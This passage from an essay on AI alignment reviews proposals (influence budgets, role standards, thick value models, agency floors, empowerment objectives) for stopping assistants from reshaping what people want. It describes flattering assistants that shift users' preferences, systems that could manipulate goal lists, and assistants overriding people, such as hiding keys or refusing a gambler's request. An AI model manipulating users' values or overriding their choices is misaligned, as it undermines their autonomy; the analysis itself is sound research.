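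The experiments by Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem because they assigned people to an assistant at random. They show that people can prefer an assistant that has just made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. But Cheng and colleagues asked their questions immediately after a single exchange, which corresponds to the first day in the video app example. Most people like support to begin with, so the supportive assistant was already ahead and didn't have to get through three bad days while people's tastes shifted. In that respect it is closer to clickbait than to the gossip plan. The studies therefore don't show whether months of flattery would change what people want from an adviser, or whether any company's training has ever led a system to bring about such a change.

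A longer experiment could test the first of these. Researchers could give one group a flattering assistant and another a frank one for three months, then switch both groups to the same frank assistant. If the first group rated it lower than the second group did, and still did so some weeks later, flattery would have changed what they wanted. It would also matter whether they noticed the change, because someone who has lost her taste for frank advice may try a better adviser and decide that he is worse. That would make the change harder to correct than bad advice alone.

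## Proposed objectives that protect the ability to choose and object

Suppose a company doesn't want its video app to turn a documentary lover into a fan of celebrity gossip. It could limit how far the app may change people, score the app on something other than their preferences, or reward it for leaving them with more choices. Researchers have proposed versions of each, but most of this work is still theoretical.

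### Limiting how far a system may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to prevent it. Their system tries to maximise a person's wellbeing over time, which for them includes both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences. Nobody can observe this directly, so the system works from an estimate. It may pursue the estimate only in ways that meet five conditions:

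- Her short-term wants, practical goals, commitments and values don't conflict with each other too much.
- Looking back at the end, she isn't too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Her preferences stay close to what they would have been under some baseline, such as no AI system or a human tutor.
- Her factual beliefs don't become less accurate, where those beliefs affect what she wants.
- The less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

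Kanwal and Tran chose these conditions themselves, though they call them meta-preferences. Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food was a meta-preference in the usual sense, because it was her own.

The third condition does most to limit influence. At each time *t*, the system compares the preferences θ that it expects her to have under its own policy π with those it expects under the baseline π₀. The gaps must add up to no more than a budget *B*:

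Σₜ *d*(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) ≤ *B*

Suppose we score the woman's taste for gossip from 0 to 10, and it would stay at 0 without the app. The app raises it to 3 on the first day, 6 on the second and 9 from the third day on. Over 30 days, the daily gaps between her taste with and without the app add up to 261. With a budget of 30, the app could keep her taste only one point higher throughout the month.

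The formula has some flaws that better mathematics could probably fix. Kanwal and Tran cap the gap at any one time, intending to limit the speed of change. But the cap limits only the gap's size, so the app could open it to the maximum on the first day. The formula also compares averages, so if an app were equally likely to push someone's politics far to the left or far to the right, the two effects could cancel out and the app would seem to have had no influence.

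The outcome is less clear if a person's meta-preferences shift. The app can't get around the five conditions by changing her opinion of them, since they don't depend on her opinion. But the second condition uses the preferences she has at the end, so if the app has made her stop minding that it changes her, she will approve in retrospect and the condition will be met. The limit on influence could still rule this out, but only if the designer gives enough weight to that one change. A measure that treats all preferences alike might give her new indifference to manipulation no more weight than a change in her taste in food.

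The most serious objection is that the result depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran concede that how people would be if left alone is the wrong baseline when addiction or discrimination has shaped what they want, and that a system may then need to intervene. This exception is reasonable for a compulsive gambler, but the humanoids would claim it too, since they treated dislike of their directive as a symptom.

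### Standards for a role and reasons behind a preference

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should aim to meet the standards of its role instead of satisfying preferences, much as a good teacher does more than please her pupils. They think companies already do this to some extent without describing it that way. When raters compare two chatbot answers, they usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would enjoy more, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

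Tan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant admits that it may be wrong about what a person wants. When the person faces a hard choice, it helps them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets their values change through reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, but it doesn't manipulate those values, and it may refuse to help the person hurt somebody else. By this standard, a chatbot that tells a man he was right to deceive his girlfriend is a bad assistant, even if he gives it the highest rating.

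But someone has to define manipulation. Tan and colleagues distinguish learning and voluntary change from adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment, but admit that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. They want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, and they leave the final description of a good assistant to society. However, society may not be an independent judge, because people who have had flattering assistants for ten years may sincerely agree that a good assistant flatters.

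*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that systems record why people prefer things. A list of someone's choices shows that she scrolled through her phone all evening, but not whether she enjoyed it or couldn't stop. Written principles are too vague to solve this, since an assistant told to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The paper calls for "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions of what people care about, why they care, and how their values fit together. If a user asked for help with healthy living, an assistant with such a model might find out whether she wanted more energy and enjoyment or just better test results.

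Researchers have already tried one method, in which a chatbot interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some of those who first wanted it to quote the Bible to her decided on reflection that she should be able to talk to mentors she trusts. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a map. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its output were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

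That is an encouraging result on a divisive question, but it doesn't show that the map would make an assistant behave well for years. The interviewer may also have helped create the values it recorded. Kanwal and Tran review research in which how people are asked changes what they prefer. For example, people are keener on a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between real moral help and subtle manipulation as an open question, and call their approach mostly theoretical.

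### Agency that other benefits can't outweigh

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) asks what should count as economic value if AI can do most intellectual work. Building on Sen's idea of capabilities, Ruan proposes valuing a project by the lasting difference it makes to people's ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. This valuation also takes account of who benefits and of environmental limits.

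In this theory, agency is both part of what makes a life good and a condition on how anyone may improve that life. People must have real options, understand the consequences, be able to refuse or leave, and be able to revise their aims. They should also have a say in running the systems that shape their choices. Ruan sets minimum levels for these, called agency floors, and no gain elsewhere can make up for pushing someone below one.

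Suppose a landlord could secretly sedate the woman who organises tenants' complaints, and that doing so would raise the life satisfaction of 1,000 tenants by one point each. Even if she lost ten points, total satisfaction would still rise by 990 points. Ruan's floor would rule out the plan whatever the total.

An obvious objection to floors is that they are paternalistic, since somebody has to decide where to set them. Ruan replies that satisfying preferences isn't neutral either, because it favours whatever institutions shaped those preferences, and that open value judgments are better than hidden ones. This is a good reply to someone who wants to avoid value judgments altogether, but less reassuring to someone who expects to lose the argument over the floors. Ruan wants democratic procedures and protections for minorities but accepts that states, companies or majorities could still capture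 them.

Ruan also warns against turning the theory into a single reward for an AI system, because a powerful system could exploit small mistakes in it. The theory is better suited to auditing a system than to training one, and Ruan deliberately leaves the formulas and tests for later work.

### Maximising what a person can do

Empowerment, in its technical sense, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as

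𝓔 = max *I*(*A*; *S′*)

Here *A* is what she does and *S′* is the state that follows. *I* is mutual information, or how much you learn about one from knowing the other, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If each action has a predictable result, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can reach. Someone who can reach eight outcomes has log₂(8) = 3 bits. A heavily sedated person who can reach only one has log₂(1) = 0 bits. Unreliable actions count for less. A working light switch gives 1 bit, but a switch that does the opposite one time in ten gives only about 0.53.

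An assistant can increase someone's empowerment without knowing what she wants. *AvE* (2020) describes one that removes obstacles for a person instead of guessing her goal and pursuing it for her. It learned to help people without information about their goals, but it couldn't outperform an assistant that knew them.

Such an assistant would avoid one of the humanoids' mistakes, because it could weigh a small danger against a lost option. Suppose Aurora can reach eight outcomes each day, and one of them requires her to drive. If the assistant takes her keys, she drops from 3 bits to log₂(7), losing about 0.19 bits that day. If she drives, she has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 3 bits a day for forty years, an expected loss of about 0.04 bits. An assistant that adds up her daily bits therefore lets her drive. But if she wanted to ride a motorbike at ten times the risk, the expected loss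 would be about 0.44 bits, and the assistant would hide the keys however much she loved riding.

Having more options doesn't always make someone better off. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer to give people broad control over things that serve none of their goals. For example, an assistant could give a woman in a locked room either ten switches that change the colours of the ceiling lights or eight buttons that each open a door she might want to use. The lights can make 1,024 patterns, or 10 bits, while the doors offer eight options, or 3 bits, so the assistant would install the lights and leave her locked in.

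Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead count the goals a person could reach. For each possible goal, the system estimates her chance of reaching it if she tried, discounted for delay. It squares these chances, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. Eight goals she could reach for certain are still worth 3 bits, while eight she would reach half the time are worth only 1. The coloured lights add nothing to the total unless one of her possible goals involves them.

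Somebody must still choose the list of possible goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system maximising this score could manipulate that choice. In their simulations of random environments, empowerment, this kind of score and a third measure they propose were correlated, but the measures agreed on the best situation only about half the time. The researchers don't claim that any of the three is a safe objective on its own.

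Both empowerment and the goal-based score can also miss the removal of desire. The retired police officer who went a day without asking for food could have walked to the kitchen. Empowerment includes that option because it measures what he could do, not what he will do. Heitzig and Potham's score may include it too, because it measures what he would achieve if he were pursuing food. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses "effective empowerment", which depends on how the person behaves. This would give a score of about 0 to a man who always sits still, but also to a monk who has decided to sweep the same yard every morning.

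Commitment causes a similar problem. If someone who could take any of eight jobs binds herself to one for life, her choice of jobs falls from 3 bits to 0. Commitments also create options, since a couple who trust each other can raise a child or buy a house together. But if a promise closes more options than it opens, the assistant has a reason to talk someone out of it even when she wants to be bound.

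More power for one person can also mean less for another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 layouts of a simulated world in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment instead, the bystander's rose in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward, but the user earned less. These are only the layouts where the harm occurred, so they don't show how common it is.

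Heitzig and Potham avoid simply adding up people's power because one person's gain could then cancel another's loss. In a simple version of their formula, the total is −log₂ Σ 2^(−*I*), where *I* is each person's power in bits and the sum runs over everyone. Two people with 3 bits each give a total of 2. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, the total is about −0.02, and even unlimited power for the first couldn't raise it above 0. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI system with this objective to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, but they leave the experiments to a companion paper.

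### Sledge's operation and Arneson's pill

We can test these proposals against the humanoids' brain surgery on Sledge and the pill that would replace Arneson's love of Sam and philosophy with a more satisfying passion for reading science. To make the pill harder to judge, we can suppose that Arneson understands exactly what it does and asks an AI system for it.

| Proposal | Sledge's operation | The pill, at Arneson's request |
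|---|---|---|
| Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence | Forbids | Forbids |
| Tan and colleagues' role standards | Forbids | Probably allows |
| Edelman and colleagues' thick models | Forbids | Can't judge |
| Ruan's agency floors | Forbids | Can't judge |
| Klyubin's empowerment | Allows | Allows |
| Heitzig and Potham's goal-based power | Forbids, but only because of what he forgets | Allows |

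The operation on Sledge would meet two of Kanwal and Tran's conditions, since he says he feels much better and he has fewer conflicting desires than before. It fails their conditions on influence and accuracy because the surgeons changed his preferences enormously and made him believe that he didn't invent the humanoids. A good assistant also wouldn't manipulate his values. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value can be an improvement if the person sees it as correcting an error or omission in the old one, but the surgeons gave Sledge no reason to think he had been wrong about the directive.

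The empowerment measures don't reliably measure Sledge's loss of the desire to resist. He can move his hands as freely after the operation as before, and the mathematics of empowerment doesn't include what he wants. The goal-based measure can take his knowledge into account, so his score falls because he no longer knows how to rebuild his weapon. But if the surgeons had left his memory intact and only made him like the humanoids, it might not have fallen at all. A system that maximised either score would have had less reason to take away people's cars and sharp knives, though, so Sledge might have had much less to resist.

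Kanwal and Tran's formula makes no exception for consent. The pill would change Arneson's preferences as much as preferences can change, so the system must refuse his request for it, unless the baseline is a pharmacist who sells the pill to anyone who asks. Tan and colleagues' assistant would make sure he understood the choice and stay neutral about which life was better. It might hesitate if the request seemed to be a whim that went against his deeper values. A thick model can show that the pill gives him no reason to value science over Sam, but it doesn't determine whether he may take it anyway.

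Ruan's floors conflict in Arneson's case. His informed consent counts in favour of giving him the pill, but his ability to revise his aims counts against it, because once he takes the pill he will never want to do anything but read. Ruan includes both in agency and doesn't say which should take priority.

### People who ask to want less

A rule strict enough to stop Arneson could also stop people with much better reasons. Suppose a gambler asks his assistant to help him lose interest in betting. He understands the odds and has wanted to stop for years. If the assistant refuses because it mustn't change what he wants, a rule meant to protect his agency would instead prevent him from acting on his own aim. Tan and colleagues count some deliberate changes as legitimate, such as practising an art to appreciate it or adopting a new way of life. Many followers of Epicurus and the Buddha also chose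 to want less after careful thought.

People can also make the same request because somebody has worn them down. The tenants in damp flats might ask for the course on lowering their expectations if they had given up on repairs. Hedonics, Inc. would benefit if a customer asked to stop wanting a yacht. A request is better evidence of what someone wants if she could also have changed her circumstances and whoever helps her doesn't profit from her wanting less. The gambler can't change his circumstances by winning reliably, and his assistant gains nothing if he stops.

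He can also start betting again if he misses it, whereas Arneson will never want to go back. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified leaving the choice to him. Arneson's case isn't quite the same, since the pill would leave him free to return to Sam and remove only his wish to. Ordinary choices can also change people's desires permanently. Having a child often does, and hardly anyone thinks an assistant should refuse to help a couple find a fertility clinic.

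An assistant could respect Arneson's request without immediately making the change permanent. It could offer him a weaker pill that wore off after a month, then ask whether he wanted another. If he said yes several times, each time after his love of Sam and philosophy had returned, he would be choosing with experience of both lives and while he still loved what he would be giving up.
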